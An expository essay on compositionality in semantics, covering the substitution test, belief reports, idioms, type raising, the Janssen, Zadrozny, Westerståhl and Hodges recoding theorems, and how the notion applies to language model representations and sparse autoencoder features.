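# Compositionality as a constraint on meaning in learned language models

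## What compositionality requires and what type raising does

Compositionality is the principle that the meanings of an expression's parts, together with the way they combine, determine what the whole expression means. The meaning of "black cat" depends on the meanings of "black" and "cat" and on the fact that the adjective modifies the noun. Philosophers and linguists have used the principle mainly to explain how people understand new sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* gives the example of a sentence about a cauliflower-shaped spacecraft from Saturn on television, which anyone who knows the words can understand without having learned the sentence in advance.

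The German logician Gottlob Frege stated a special case of the principle in 1892. Around 1970 the American logician Richard Montague made it the core of a mathematical theory of English, and most work in formal semantics still presupposes it. More recently, researchers have applied the word "compositional" to language models, which are neural networks that have learned to predict text, and to their internal states.

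All of these uses face the difficulty that any assignment of meanings can be recoded to satisfy the principle. Several mathematical results show how, the best known being a theorem by Wlodek Zadrozny (1994). What we learn when a language or a model is called compositional therefore depends on what the principle requires, which is rather little, and on what a recoding does to the meanings it replaces.

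### The condition and the substitution test

Let m be a meaning assignment, i.e. a function that gives each expression of a language a meaning. The grammar of the language supplies operations that build larger expressions from smaller ones. If F is the operation that joins a subject to a predicate, then F("dogs", "bark") is the sentence "dogs bark". In the formulation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) takes over from Montague, m is compositional if for every such operation F there is a function G on meanings such that

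m(F(a, b)) = G(m(a), m(b))

for all expressions a and b that F can combine. G is the composition function for F. Its only inputs are the two meanings. The wording of a and b, and the way a was itself put together, play no further role. Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, give an illustration. Suppose "the kitten ate the treat" and "the treat was eaten by the kitten" have the same meaning. Then no later step of composition can depend on which of the two noun phrases was the subject, because that information is no longer there.

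The condition leaves open what meanings are, so m may assign ideas, sets, truth values or lists of numbers. It also leaves open what G is. The medieval logician John Buridan held that a complex expression signifies the sum of what its non-logical words signify. Pagin and Westerståhl point out in *Compositionality* that summing alone cannot work, since "All A's are B's" and "All B's are A's" have the same words and so the same sum. The modern condition avoids this problem by allowing G to treat its two inputs differently and to differ for each grammatical operation.

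The substitution test is an equivalent condition that is easier to apply. Compositionality fails if swapping a part for another with the same meaning changes the meaning of the whole. To see why, suppose that m is compositional and that a and a′ have the same meaning. Then G receives the same inputs for F(a, b) as for F(a′, b), so it must return the same output.

Pagin and Westerståhl also prove the converse. Assume that swapping synonyms, in one position or several at once, never changes the meaning of a whole. For two meanings x and y, pick any expressions a and b that have those meanings and that F can combine, and let G(x, y) be m(F(a, b)). By assumption, any other choice of such expressions would give the same result, so G is well defined. If no such expressions exist, G can stay undefined for x and y. The proof also assumes that every part of a meaningful expression is meaningful.

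The G in this proof is a lookup table, so it need not follow any recognisable rule. Pelletier, in *Semantic Compositionality*, imagines a language in which "My house is large" means that my house is large, while "My house is yellow" means that my turtle is yellow. A function can produce these meanings by treating size adjectives normally and, for colour adjectives, replacing the subject with the speaker's favourite pet. The language therefore meets the formal condition for compositionality, though most people would refuse to call it compositional.

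To fail the substitution test, a meaning assignment needs at least two expressions with the same meaning. If m is one-to-one, so that m(a) = m(a′) only when a and a′ are the same expression, the test only permits replacing an expression with itself, which changes nothing. Every one-to-one assignment therefore passes, whatever the meanings are, including one that makes each expression its own meaning. An assignment that gives all expressions a single meaning also passes, because no whole can differ in meaning from any other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the awkward consequence that one could make a non-compositional language compositional simply by removing a few redundant words.

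### Belief reports and idioms

English appears to have synonyms, such as "child doctor" and "pediatrician", so the test can be applied to it. "John believes that Fred is a child doctor" may be true while "John believes that Fred is a pediatrician" is false, for instance because John wrongly thinks that pediatricians are a special kind of child doctor. The facts about the world are the same for both sentences, so if they differ in truth value, they must differ in meaning. Yet they have the same structure, and their corresponding parts are synonymous. So m appears to fail the test, and Pagin and Westerståhl report that Pelletier drew this conclusion in 1994.

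Defenders of compositionality have several ways out. They can say that John's confusion about a word is beside the point: the words in the report are the speaker's, and if John has the belief that the embedded sentence expresses, both reports are true. They can also deny that English has any exact synonyms. In that case the test has nothing left to swap and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, compositionality is true but vacuously so. Pagin and Westerståhl sketch a more interesting reply, in which the report relates John to a proposition and also to a way of thinking of it that goes with particular words:

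Believes(John, that Fred is a child doctor, W("Fred is a child doctor"))

Here W maps a sentence to the way of thinking associated with it. The embedded sentence now occurs twice, once in ordinary use and once in quotation. Because a quoted expression stands for itself, swapping "pediatrician" for "child doctor" in the quotation is no longer a swap of synonyms. Pagin and Westerståhl offer this analysis as evidence that a counterexample from belief reports is hard to establish. It does support that claim, though they do not insist that the analysis itself is correct.

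How much trouble belief reports cause depends on how finely m distinguishes meanings. In Montague's theory, the meaning of a sentence is roughly the set of possible circumstances in which it is true. All tautologies then have the same meaning, although people believe some and not others. An older proposal, going back to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, builds the meanings of the parts into the meaning of the whole, which separates "Green grass is green" from "White snow is white". But "woodchuck" and "groundhog" name the same species, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) observes that the proposal still treats a belief that Phil is a woodchuck as a belief that Phil is a groundhog. A theorist can separate these too, but each such refinement removes synonyms and brings m closer to a one-to-one assignment, which is automatically compositional.

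Idioms raise a different problem. If "bucket" and "pail" are synonyms, then "kicked the bucket" and "kicked the pail" should have the same meaning, but only "kicked the bucket" can mean "died". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a straightforward failure of the test. Pagin and Westerståhl reply that the test presupposes unambiguous expressions, and that "kick the bucket" has two meanings, so one must disambiguate it first. A linguist might enter the idiom in the dictionary as a single item. "Bucket" is then no more a part of it than "cat" is a part of "cattle", so there is nothing to swap. Alternatively, the grammar might form the idiom by a special operation that does not apply to "kick" and "the pail".

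Either move restores compositionality, but either can look like cheating. One linguist estimates that English has about twenty-five thousand idioms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it question-begging to reclassify them as words without clear grounds that are independent of meaning. Such grounds exist for some idioms. "Kick the bucket" loses its idiomatic meaning in "The bucket was kicked by John", which suggests that the phrase is frozen, whereas "pull strings" keeps its meaning in "Strings were pulled". Nefdt and Potts also give the example of pulling legal strings, where the adjective seems to modify a meaningful part of the idiom. Treating an idiom as a word is therefore plausible for "kick the bucket" but much less so for "pull strings". Nefdt and Potts accordingly read the principle as the conditional claim that if the grammar divides an expression into parts, then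 some compositional analysis of those parts must be correct.

### Type raising

Semanticists also change meanings for reasons other than rescuing the principle from a counterexample. In the standard example, the obvious meaning for the name "John" is the person John, and the obvious meaning for "walks" is the set of individuals who walk. "John walks" is then true if John is in the set. "Every man walks" has the same grammatical form, but there is no individual for "every man" to denote. Some earlier proposals had "every pig" denote a universal pig, which led the philosopher David Lewis to ask what colour such a pig would be.

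Montague solved this by letting "every man" denote the set of properties that every man has. "Every man walks" is true if walking is one of them. He then treated names the same way, so that "John" denotes the set of John's properties rather than John himself, and "John walks" is true if walking is in that set. This is type raising, which replaces an expression's meaning with a richer object, usually a function, from which the old meaning can be recovered.

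Winter (2022), in *On Partee's "Noun Phrase Interpretation and Type-Shifting Principles"*, works through the sentence "Berg smiled". The operation LIFT takes an individual x to the function λP.P(x), which returns "true" for a property P exactly when x has P. Such a function carries the same information as a set of properties. LIFT takes Berg to λP.P(berg), and applying that function to the property of smiling gives smile(berg), the same result as applying the property directly to Berg. The name is now the function and the verb its argument, but the sentence is true in the same circumstances.

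One reason for type raising is that it lets "and" join a name to a phrase that cannot denote an individual, as in "King John and every peasant". The usual treatment of "and" requires both sides to have meanings of the same type. Once the name denotes a set of properties, as "every peasant" does, "and" can take the overlap of the two sets. "King John and every peasant smiled" is then true if smiling is a property of King John and of every peasant.

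The same approach also helps explain where the word "ever" can appear. It is acceptable in "No man ever walks" but not in "A man ever walks". In 1980 the linguist William Ladusaw, using the theory of noun phrases that grew out of Montague's, proposed that "ever" needs an expression that allows inferences from a larger set to a smaller one. "No" qualifies because if no man walks, then no father walks. Later work refined the proposal, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a widely acknowledged success for formal semantics.

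Linguistic evidence also bears on the choice of type, and some of it went against Montague. The linguist Barbara Partee noted that one can say "Berg came in. He looked tired", but hardly "Every composer came in. He looked tired". In her account, as Winter explains, names start out denoting individuals, which lets a later "he" refer back to them, and LIFT applies only where the rest of the sentence requires it.

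A name's original meaning can be recovered after raising. The raised meaning of "Berg" is the set of Berg's properties, which picks out exactly one person because only Berg has the property of being identical to Berg. Partee's operation LOWER maps this set back to Berg. LOWER is generally undefined for "every composer", whose meaning was not formed by raising an individual.

LIFT never gives two individuals the same raised meaning, so two names are synonyms after type raising exactly when they were before. "Cicero" and "Tully" name the same Roman, so they also have the same raised meaning. If swapping them changed the meaning of some sentence before type raising, it still does afterwards, provided the sentences keep their meanings. Ordinary type raising therefore cannot turn an assignment that fails the substitution test on names into one that passes. Any recoding that does so must change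 which expressions are synonymous, either by separating some that had the same meaning or by merging some that did not.

### Languages, behaviour and internal representations

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, drawing on the vectors of the tokens before it. The model uses the output of the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and the vector of activations for an input at a given layer is the network's representation of that input.

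A feature is a property of the input that the network is said to encode, such as being in French or mentioning a city. Researchers usually take a feature to correspond to a direction in the space of activation vectors: the further a vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. They do not know the directions in advance. A common way of finding them is to train a second, small network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary:

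x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The d's are the dictionary vectors, b is a constant vector, and nearly all the f's are zero for any one input. Researchers read the texts for which a given f is large and try to name what those texts have in common. The name remains a hypothesis because training rewards the SAE for reconstructing x accurately from few dictionary vectors, not for finding human concepts.

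The word "compositional" can apply to a language, to a model's behaviour or to its internal representations, and evidence about one is not automatically evidence about another. A language is compositional relative to a grammar and an assignment of meanings, regardless of who uses it or how. Chess notation shows that people can understand new expressions in a language that may not be compositional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the line "Bb5", which records that a bishop moves to the square b5, but not which bishop moves or where it comes from. If the line means a particular move, the notation is arguably not compositional. Players can still follow games they have never seen, because they know the starting position and keep track of the board.

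Nefdt and Potts distinguish "outcome compositionality", where behaviour merely looks compositional, from "process compositionality", where the speaker actually carries out the steps of a compositional analysis. A person who uses "better late than never" correctly may be assembling it from its words or reciting it whole. Nefdt and Potts think that large language models do arrive at compositional processes, at least in some instances, and that this may explain their success with new expressions. But that success is an outcome, a matter of which outputs follow which inputs, so one has to look inside the model to find out whether a compositional process produced it.

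Let h(e) be the model's vector for expression e at some layer. These internal representations meet the formal condition if there is a function G with h(F(a, b)) = G(h(a), h(b)). Two different inputs will hardly ever produce exactly the same several thousand numbers, so in practice h is one-to-one and passes the substitution test for the reason given above, with a lookup table for G. Researchers who explain a model's behaviour feature by feature need much more, e.g. that whatever the model encodes for "black" in "black cat" is also present in "black dog" and has the same effect there.

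## Proofs that any assignment of meanings can be made compositional

With a fixed grammar, some meaning assignments fail the substitution test, so a proof that any assignment can be made compositional must let either the grammar or the meanings vary. Janssen (1986), in *Foundations and applications of Montague grammar*, keeps the sentences and their meanings but replaces the grammar. An argument that the logician Johan van Benthem gave in the 1980s keeps the grammar and the meanings of words but doesn't constrain the meanings of longer expressions. Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, keeps the grammar and replaces all the meanings with richer ones from which the old ones can be recovered. Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, examines all three arguments and gives a one-line proof of Zadrozny's result.

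### Janssen: a new grammar

Changing the grammar is sometimes a sensible way to make meanings compositional. Janssen's example is a language of numerals that may begin with zeros, so that 7 and 007 both mean the number seven. Suppose the grammar builds a numeral by writing a digit in front of a shorter numeral. Putting 2 in front of 7 gives 27, but putting 2 in front of 007 gives 2007. Since 7 and 007 are synonyms but 27 and 2007 are not, no composition function exists. If the grammar instead writes each new digit at the end, numeral n followed by digit d means 10 × m(n) + m(d), so a composition function does exist. This changes how the numerals are divided into parts, but not the numerals themselves or their meanings.

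Janssen proved that any assignment of meanings to the sentences of a recursively enumerable language can be made compositional by choosing a suitable grammar. A language is recursively enumerable if some algorithm could list its sentences. The grammar has finitely many operations and generates exactly the sentences of the language, and a compositional assignment defined on it gives those sentences exactly their original meanings.

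The proof starts from rewriting rules, each of which replaces one string of symbols with another. Every recursively enumerable language has a finite set of such rules. Janssen turns each rule into an operation of the new grammar and adds a marker that shows where in the string the next rule applies. Take the rules "S becomes *dogs* VP" and "VP becomes *bark*", and write the marker as a vertical bar. The new grammar then builds "dogs bark" as follows:

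S → |S → |dogs VP → dogs |VP → dogs |bark → dogs bark

The five operations insert the marker, apply the first rule, move the marker, apply the second rule and delete the marker. Each unfinished string means itself, so every operation except the last does to meanings exactly what it does to strings. On meanings, the last operation deletes the marker and then returns the meaning that m gives to the finished sentence.

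In this grammar the only immediate part of "dogs bark" is "dogs |bark", whose meaning is a string of symbols. The word "dogs" is not a part of the sentence at all. The substitution test cannot fail, because no two unfinished strings are synonyms, and no operation takes a finished sentence as its input. For the same reason, "Fred is a child doctor" is no longer a part of "John believes that Fred is a child doctor", so nobody can swap it for a synonym, and belief reports stop being a problem.

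Janssen's handbook chapter *Compositionality* (1997) gives a second version of the proof, in which the operations imitate the steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. If m is computable, so are all the operations. Janssen never recommended such grammars for practical use, because they ignore whatever structure the language has.

### Van Benthem: fixing only the words

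Van Benthem's argument, which Westerståhl quotes, does not change the grammar. It applies when the expressions form a free algebra, which means that the grammar can build each of them in only one way. Arithmetic without brackets does not meet this condition, because one can build "2 + 3 × 4" by adding first, which gives 20, or by multiplying first, which gives 14. Brackets specify which operation comes first. For natural languages, semanticists usually get the same effect by assigning meanings to derivations, which record how the grammar built an expression, instead of to strings of words.

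We can choose any meanings for the words and, for each grammatical operation F, any function G on meanings that takes the same number of inputs. Exactly one compositional assignment agrees with all these choices. To find an expression's meaning, we look up the meanings of its words and apply the corresponding G wherever the grammar applied an F. Each expression has only one derivation, so this calculation gives only one answer. Janssen points out that otherwise two operations might produce the same expression while the corresponding functions produced different meanings.

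Van Benthem concluded that compositionality by itself puts no significant constraint on semantic theory. It certainly allows odd theories. Suppose "black" means the set of black things, "cat" means the set of cats, and the function G combines these meanings by returning everything that belongs to neither set. This assignment is compositional, even though "black cat" applies to snow and white horses.

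The argument, however, fixes only the meanings of words in advance, so it does not show that we can get "black cat" to mean what it actually means. If we also fix the meanings of some longer expressions, as we do when we say what "kick the bucket" means or when a belief report is true, the calculated meanings may contradict them. Van Benthem's result is therefore weaker than a proof that every assignment m, defined on both words and longer expressions, has a compositional recoding.

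### Zadrozny: a table for every expression

Zadrozny proves that stronger claim. He assumes a single grammatical operation, which puts one expression before another and which he writes as a dot. Grouping matters, so (a.b).c and a.(b.c) are different expressions. Let S be the set of all expressions, M any set of meanings, and m any function from S to M. The theorem says that there is a function μ, which gives every expression a function as its new meaning, such that for all s and t in S

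μ(s.t) = μ(s)(μ(t)).

This equation gives the new meaning of a whole as the new meaning of its first part applied to the new meaning of its second part. So μ is compositional, and its composition function is function application, which Montague's followers use for "Berg smiled". The theorem adds a second equation,

μ(s)(s) = m(s),

which recovers the old meaning of s by applying its new meaning to the expression s itself. Zadrozny had already announced the theorem in 1992, in the conference paper *On compositional semantics*.

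In set theory a function is a set of pairs, each consisting of an input and its output. Any table will therefore do as a function, however arbitrary its entries, and Zadrozny writes into the table for s exactly what the theorem needs:

μ(s) = {⟨s, m(s)⟩} ∪ {⟨μ(t), μ(s.t)⟩ : t ∈ S}

The first pair stores the old meaning of s. Each of the other pairs maps the new meaning of some expression t to the new meaning of s.t. Looking up the entries confirms the theorem, since the entry for s is m(s) and the entry for μ(t) is μ(s.t), as the two equations require. If the grammar does not allow s and t to combine, one leaves out the entry for μ(t).

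A table is a function only if it never pairs one input with two different outputs. This condition would fail if two expressions t and t′ had the same new meaning while s.t and s.t′ had different ones. The first pair prevents this, because the table for t has the expression t as an input, while the table for t′ has only t′ and other tables as inputs. Different expressions therefore have different new meanings, so μ is one-to-one and automatically passes the substitution test.

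### "High seas" and "high wall"

Zadrozny illustrates the method with the idiom "high seas". A high wall is a wall that is high, but the high seas are open waters, even when they are calm. His miniature language has five expressions: "seas", "wall", "high", "high wall" and "high seas". In their tables below, an arrow points from each input to its output.

| Expression | Entry for the old meaning | Entries for combinations |
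|---|---|---|
| seas | seas → m(seas) | none |
| wall | wall → m(wall) | none |
| high | high → m(high) | μ(wall) → μ(high.wall); μ(seas) → μ(high.seas) |
| high.wall | high.wall → high(m(wall)) | none |
| high.seas | high.seas → open(m(sea)) | none |

Here high(…) is the ordinary operation that turns the meaning of "wall" into the meaning of "high wall", and open(…) turns the meaning of "sea" into the meaning of "open sea".

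To interpret "high seas", we apply μ(high) to μ(seas). The last entry in the row for "high" gives μ(high.seas), which is itself a table. Looking up "high.seas" in that table gives open(m(sea)), the idiomatic meaning. The same two steps give high(m(wall)) for "high wall", so the idiom is as compositional as the ordinary phrase.

Adding the word "building" requires one more entry in the table for "high", plus new tables for "building" and "high building". The new entry need not resemble the one for "wall". Zadrozny observes that people who call "high wall" compositional have in mind a uniform rule that "high X" means high(m(X)) for every X. The formal definition does not require uniformity, as Pelletier's language of houses and turtles showed.

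Zadrozny shows that logical words can have irregular meanings too. The formula "a or (b and c)" can mean what "(a or b) and c" normally means, while "a or b" and "b and c" keep their usual meanings. If a is true and c is false, the formula is true on its normal reading and false on the new one. To fit "or" and "and" into a grammar with one operation, Zadrozny writes them in front of the expressions they connect and treats them as additional words. "Or" then has its own table, with one entry for a pair of simple sentences and an unrelated entry for a simple sentence paired with a conjunction.

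### Sets that contain themselves

The equation for μ(s) has μ on both sides, so it does not yet define μ. In a small language such as the one above, this is not a problem, because one can write the tables for the longest expressions first and work back to the words. In richer languages, there may be no expression to start from. Suppose an expression a can combine with itself, as "very" does in "very very". The theorem then requires μ(a.a) = μ(a)(μ(a)), so the function μ(a) must accept itself as an input. A function is a set of pairs, so one of the pairs in μ(a) must have μ(a) itself as its first member.

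The axiom of foundation in standard set theory rules this out. It also rules out endless chains of sets in which each set contains the next. Such chains arise whenever expressions can grow without limit, because μ(s) contains μ(s.t), which contains μ((s.t).u), and so on.

Zadrozny therefore works in a different set theory, which the logician Peter Aczel developed. It replaces the axiom of foundation with one that allows non-well-founded sets, such as a set x with x = {x}, and it is consistent if standard set theory is. Its main tool is the solution lemma. Take any collection of equations, each with a variable on the left and a set built from variables and known sets on the right. If no variable is on the left more than once, the collection has exactly one solution. Zadrozny uses a variable X for each unknown table and writes one equation per expression:

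Xₛ = {⟨s, m(s)⟩} ∪ {⟨Xₜ, Xₛ.ₜ⟩ : t ∈ S}

The lemma then supplies all the tables at once.

Westerståhl finds nothing circular in the task itself, which is only to list what happens when expressions combine. He gives a nearly equivalent table that uses ordinary sets:

ν(a) = {⟨⟨a, 0⟩, m(a)⟩} ∪ {⟨⟨b, 1⟩, m(a.b)⟩ : b and a.b are in the language}

The inputs are now labelled expressions and the outputs are old meanings, so no table has to contain another. The label 0 marks the entry for a on its own, and the label 1 marks entries for a followed by something else. Without the labels, the entry for a alone would clash with the entry for a.a.

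A composition function for these tables, which Westerståhl calls APP*, can recover a and b from the entries labelled 0 and return the table ν(a.b). This is not quite function application, because looking up ⟨b, 1⟩ in ν(a) gives only the old meaning of a.b, whereas the new meaning is a whole table. Lappin and Zadrozny insist on the difference in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, because a function that really applies to itself cannot be an ordinary set. They are correct, but the difference matters only to someone who wants function application in particular, since compositionality allows any composition function.

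### Recovering old meanings with an end marker

In the theorem above, one recovers the old meaning of s by looking up s, so the input is different for every expression. Zadrozny also offers a version that uses the same input for every expression, an end marker $ that works like the full stop after a sentence. The table for s then begins with ⟨$, m(s)⟩ instead of ⟨s, m(s)⟩. Lappin and Zadrozny favour such a marker because the original entry makes an expression's spelling part of its meaning, so no two expressions could be synonyms.

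However, the tables with the end marker do not work for every m. Suppose the miniature language also contains "oceans", with the same old meaning as "seas", and "high oceans" means oceans with high waves. Neither noun combines with anything to its right, so both have the same table, whose only entry is $ → m(seas). The table for "high" would then need two different outputs for that one input, so it would not be a function. In the original tables, the spelling in the entries distinguished "seas" from "oceans".

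The logician Wilfrid Hodges found a way to separate only the expressions that need separating. *Compositionality in Context* (Baltag, van Benthem and Westerståhl, 2020) describes his method, in which two expressions get the same new meaning if they fit into the same grammatical positions and swapping them never changes the old meaning of any larger expression. "Seas" and "oceans" then differ in meaning because swapping them after "high" changes the meaning of the phrase, while words that are interchangeable everywhere remain synonyms. The old meanings can still be recovered, since expressions with the same new meaning always had the same old one. The new assignment is compositional for any m that covers the whole language, and the method needs no unusual sets.

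### Computable tables and meaningful letters

Zadrozny proves that if the set of expressions and the old assignment m are computable, then the new assignment μ is computable too. Requiring that a computer be able to produce the new meanings therefore does not exclude his tables. Suppose one program lists all the expressions and a second computes m(s) for any expression s. A third program can then go through the expressions, form their combinations, call the second program for the old meanings and print the table entries one by one. If the language is infinite, the third program never finishes, but it eventually prints every entry.

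Janssen's handbook chapter questions how far this result extends. If an algorithm computes which expressions combine, the resulting language must be recursive, meaning that an algorithm can decide whether any given string belongs to it. Janssen's own theorem also covers languages whose sentences an algorithm can list, but for which no algorithm can always tell when a string is not a sentence. Still, Zadrozny's construction applies to recursive languages as much as to any others, and only narrower limits on the permitted functions block it.

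The smallest parts don't have to be words either. The theorem holds for any alphabet of basic symbols, so one could begin by assigning meanings to speech sounds or even to letters, which Zadrozny calls one of the more bizarre consequences of the theorem. Suppose the grammar builds "cat" by joining "c" to "a" and then adding "t". The new meaning of "cat" is then μ(c)(μ(a))(μ(t)), a table in which the entry for "cat" is the old meaning. The letter "c" can have any old meaning, or a dummy value. Its new meaning is in effect a dictionary of everything that begins with "c". Since "cat" is one entry in it and "car" another, the letters determine the meaning of the word, although none of them contributes anything that one would recognise as a meaning.

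### Westerståhl: pairing each expression with its meaning

Westerståhl reaches the same result without tables, equations or special sets. Given any assignment m, let the new meaning of each expression be the pair of the expression itself and its old meaning:

m′(a) = ⟨a, m(a)⟩

The second member of the pair is the old meaning, so nothing is lost. The first member is different for every expression, so m′ is one-to-one and therefore compositional. If F is a grammatical operation that joins two expressions, its composition function is

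G(⟨a, x⟩, ⟨b, y⟩) = ⟨F(a, b), m(F(a, b))⟩.

G takes the expressions a and b from the two pairs, joins them as the grammar would, and looks up what m assigns to the result. For example, from ⟨high, m(high)⟩ and ⟨seas, m(seas)⟩, it forms "high seas" and returns that phrase with the meaning "open sea". Belief reports work the same way. "Child doctor" and "pediatrician" may have the same meaning under m, but their new meanings have different first members, so G can return different results for the two reports about John. Westerståhl presents the construction as obviously trivial and uses it to argue that the longer proofs show no more about compositionality than this one does.

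Kracht (2009), in *Compositionality: The Very Idea*, describes the same trick for a grammar that builds expressions and meanings side by side. He explains that it works because what the theory calls the meaning already contains the string of words. The formula for G confirms this, since it takes the old meanings x and y of the two parts as inputs but leaves them out of its output. If we shuffled the old meanings of all the words but kept those of the longer expressions the same, G would still pair every phrase with the same old meaning as before.

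## Whether the proofs show that compositionality is empty

Zadrozny concluded from his theorem that compositionality, as semanticists usually define it, is formally vacuous. His argument has three steps:

1. Every meaning assignment m has a compositional recoding μ from which one can recover m.
2. μ is as good a semantics for the language as m.
3. Compositionality therefore rules out no semantics.

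The dispute is about whether a recoding is as good a semantics as the original. Nobody disputes that the recodings exist, since pairing each expression with its old meaning already produces one.

### Whether the tables still give the meanings

The philosophers Ali Kazmi and Francis Jeffry Pelletier objected in 1998 that μ is a different assignment from m. It gives "wall" a table where m gave it a meaning, so the fact that μ is compositional shows nothing about m. Lappin and Zadrozny reply that semanticists have been replacing meanings with functions since Montague, and that differing from m is no objection to μ, because any recoding would differ from m. The comparison with Montague helps them less than it seems to, because ordinary type raising leaves synonymous names synonymous, so it cannot turn an assignment that fails the substitution test on those names into a compositional one. Zadrozny's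 tables can do this for every assignment, by changing which expressions are synonyms.

Kazmi and Pelletier also argued that the identity function, which makes every expression its own meaning, would do just as well as μ. It is compositional, and applying m to an expression recovers its old meaning, yet nobody would call a list of expressions a semantics. Lappin and Zadrozny replied that the identity function only returns the input that m needs, whereas a table contains the old meaning itself. They are right about this difference, but the pairs ⟨a, m(a)⟩ also contain the old meanings, and they are almost as trivial as the identity function.

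Westerståhl objects to how the tables achieve compositionality. If a₁ and a₂ have the same meaning under m but a₁.b and a₂.b do not, the tables for a₁ and a₂ differ, so the counterexample disappears. Yet the only reason for giving a₁ and a₂ different meanings is that compositionality requires it, since nobody has found anything else about them that would explain the difference.

Josh Dever made a related point in *Compositionality as Methodology* (1999). He called the stored old meaning in each table "manifest" and the entries for combinations "occult". Pelletier writes in a bibliography of the subject that the manifest meanings never play a role. As with the pairs ⟨a, m(a)⟩, one could replace the old meaning of "high" with that of "purple", and "high seas" would still mean "open sea".

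### A repair with a reason behind it

Changing the meanings to save compositionality need not be arbitrary. Westerståhl discusses two short discourses:

- A man is walking in the park. He whistles.
- It isn't the case that every man isn't walking in the park. He whistles.

Both opening sentences are true exactly when at least one man is walking in the park, so they are synonyms if the meaning of a sentence is its truth conditions. But "he" can refer back to the man only after "A man is walking in the park", so swapping one opening sentence for the other changes the meaning of the discourse. Truth conditions therefore fail the substitution test.

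The remedy is dynamic predicate logic. Groenendijk and Stokhof, who invented it, explain in *Why compositionality?* (2005) that they wanted a compositional alternative to discourse representation theory, which places a level of representation between a sentence and its meaning. They preferred to stay neutral on whether semantics needs such a level.

In dynamic predicate logic, the meaning of a sentence is a relation between inputs and outputs. Each input or output is a record of what the variables behind the pronouns stand for. Let x be the variable behind "a man" and "he". The rules are then as follows:

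- "A man is walking in the park" takes any input and returns, for each man walking in the park, an output in which x stands for him.
- "He whistles" returns its input unchanged if x stands for someone who whistles, and otherwise returns nothing.
- A negated sentence returns its input unchanged if the sentence without the negation would return nothing, and otherwise returns nothing.

A sentence is true for an input if it returns at least one output, and in a discourse each sentence takes the outputs of the previous one as its inputs. Suppose Al is the only man walking in the park, and x already stands for Bo. After "A man is walking in the park", x stands for Al, so "He whistles" is true if Al whistles. The sentence with two negations is also true, but its outer negation returns the input unchanged. So x still stands for Bo, and "He whistles" is true if Bo whistles.

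Dynamic predicate logic and Zadrozny's tables both give the two opening sentences different meanings. The tables do so with a separate entry for each discourse, so we can't work out the entries for "He looks tired" from those for "He whistles". Dynamic predicate logic uses a rule for negation that applies to every negated sentence. That rule also implies that "he" cannot refer back to "a man" in "It isn't the case that a man is walking in the park. He whistles". A semanticist could discover this behaviour of negation and pronouns without caring about compositionality.

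### Two notions of synonymy

Lappin and Zadrozny deny that their tables disregard synonymy, and distinguish two notions of it. One is sameness of meaning, according to m or speakers' intuitions. The other is interchangeability, which also requires that swapping the two expressions never changes the meaning of a longer expression. If swapping "child doctor" and "pediatrician" can change the meaning of a belief report, the two have the same meaning but are not interchangeable.

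The main new result of Lappin and Zadrozny is a proof that μ can give interchangeable expressions the same new meaning. It uses the tables with an end marker, and it relies on the fact that the equations for the tables have exactly one solution. They illustrate the idea with two simpler equations:

X₁ = {p, X₁, {X₂}}  and  X₂ = {p, X₂, {X₁}}

Exchanging X₁ and X₂ turns each equation into the other, so exchanging the sets that solve the equations also gives a solution. Since there is only one solution, the two sets are the same. The equations for interchangeable expressions have the same symmetry, so their tables are the same too. The proof is less general than they thought, because the tables with an end marker do not work for every m, as the example of "seas" and "oceans" showed. But Hodges's method gives the result they wanted without this problem.

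Lappin and Zadrozny point out that no compositional assignment can give two expressions the same meaning if replacing one with the other changes the meaning of a longer expression. Critics who want μ to preserve sameness of meaning are therefore asking for more than the definition of compositionality requires.

This is correct. Suppose that μ is compositional, that one can recover the old meaning of an expression from its new meaning alone, and that expressions with the same old meaning always have the same new one. Because the old meanings are recoverable, expressions with the same new meaning also had the same old one, so m and μ have exactly the same synonyms. Whether an assignment passes the substitution test depends only on which expressions are synonyms, so m passes if μ does. A compositional recoding that preserves sameness of meaning therefore exists only if m was already compositional,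 whereas without that requirement one always exists.

Hodges (2001) shows how little one has to change. In *Questions about Compositionality*, Westerståhl connects this work with Frege's maxim that we should never ask what a word means in isolation, but always consider it as part of a sentence. A frame is an expression with a gap, such as "x knows some students". Hodges counts e and f as synonyms if they fit into the same frames and m(G(e)) = m(G(f)) for every such frame G. The method works even if m covers only sentences, as long as every expression is part of some sentence.

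Hodges's assignment makes as few new distinctions as possible. Suppose ν is any compositional assignment from which one can recover m, and synonyms under ν always fit into the same frames. If ν(e) = ν(f), then ν(G(e)) = ν(G(f)) for every frame G, because ν is compositional. It follows that m(G(e)) = m(G(f)), because one can recover m from ν. So e and f are also synonyms under Hodges's assignment. Every such ν must therefore separate any pair that Hodges's assignment separates. If m already passes the substitution test and its synonyms fit into the same frames, Hodges's assignment does not separate any of them.

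The pairs of expressions that must be given different meanings are exactly the obstacles to compositionality. In the park example, Hodges's method gives the two opening sentences different meanings, as dynamic predicate logic does. However, Hodges's method only sorts expressions into groups of synonyms and doesn't specify what the members of a group mean. Someone still has to discover that the sentences differ in how they affect later pronouns.

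In some languages, even the smallest change that makes a meaning function compositional gives every sentence a different meaning. The sentence "'Pediatrician' begins with a p" is true, but replacing "pediatrician" with "child doctor" makes it false. Westerståhl proves that if a language can quote its own sentences and describe their spelling, any compositional meaning function that never gives a true and a false sentence the same meaning must be one-to-one on sentences. This is because, for any two different sentences, some statement about spelling is true of one and false of the other. One can leave quotation out of the language under study, and Westerståhl compares such restrictions to natural scientists ignoring some details to bring out a regularity.

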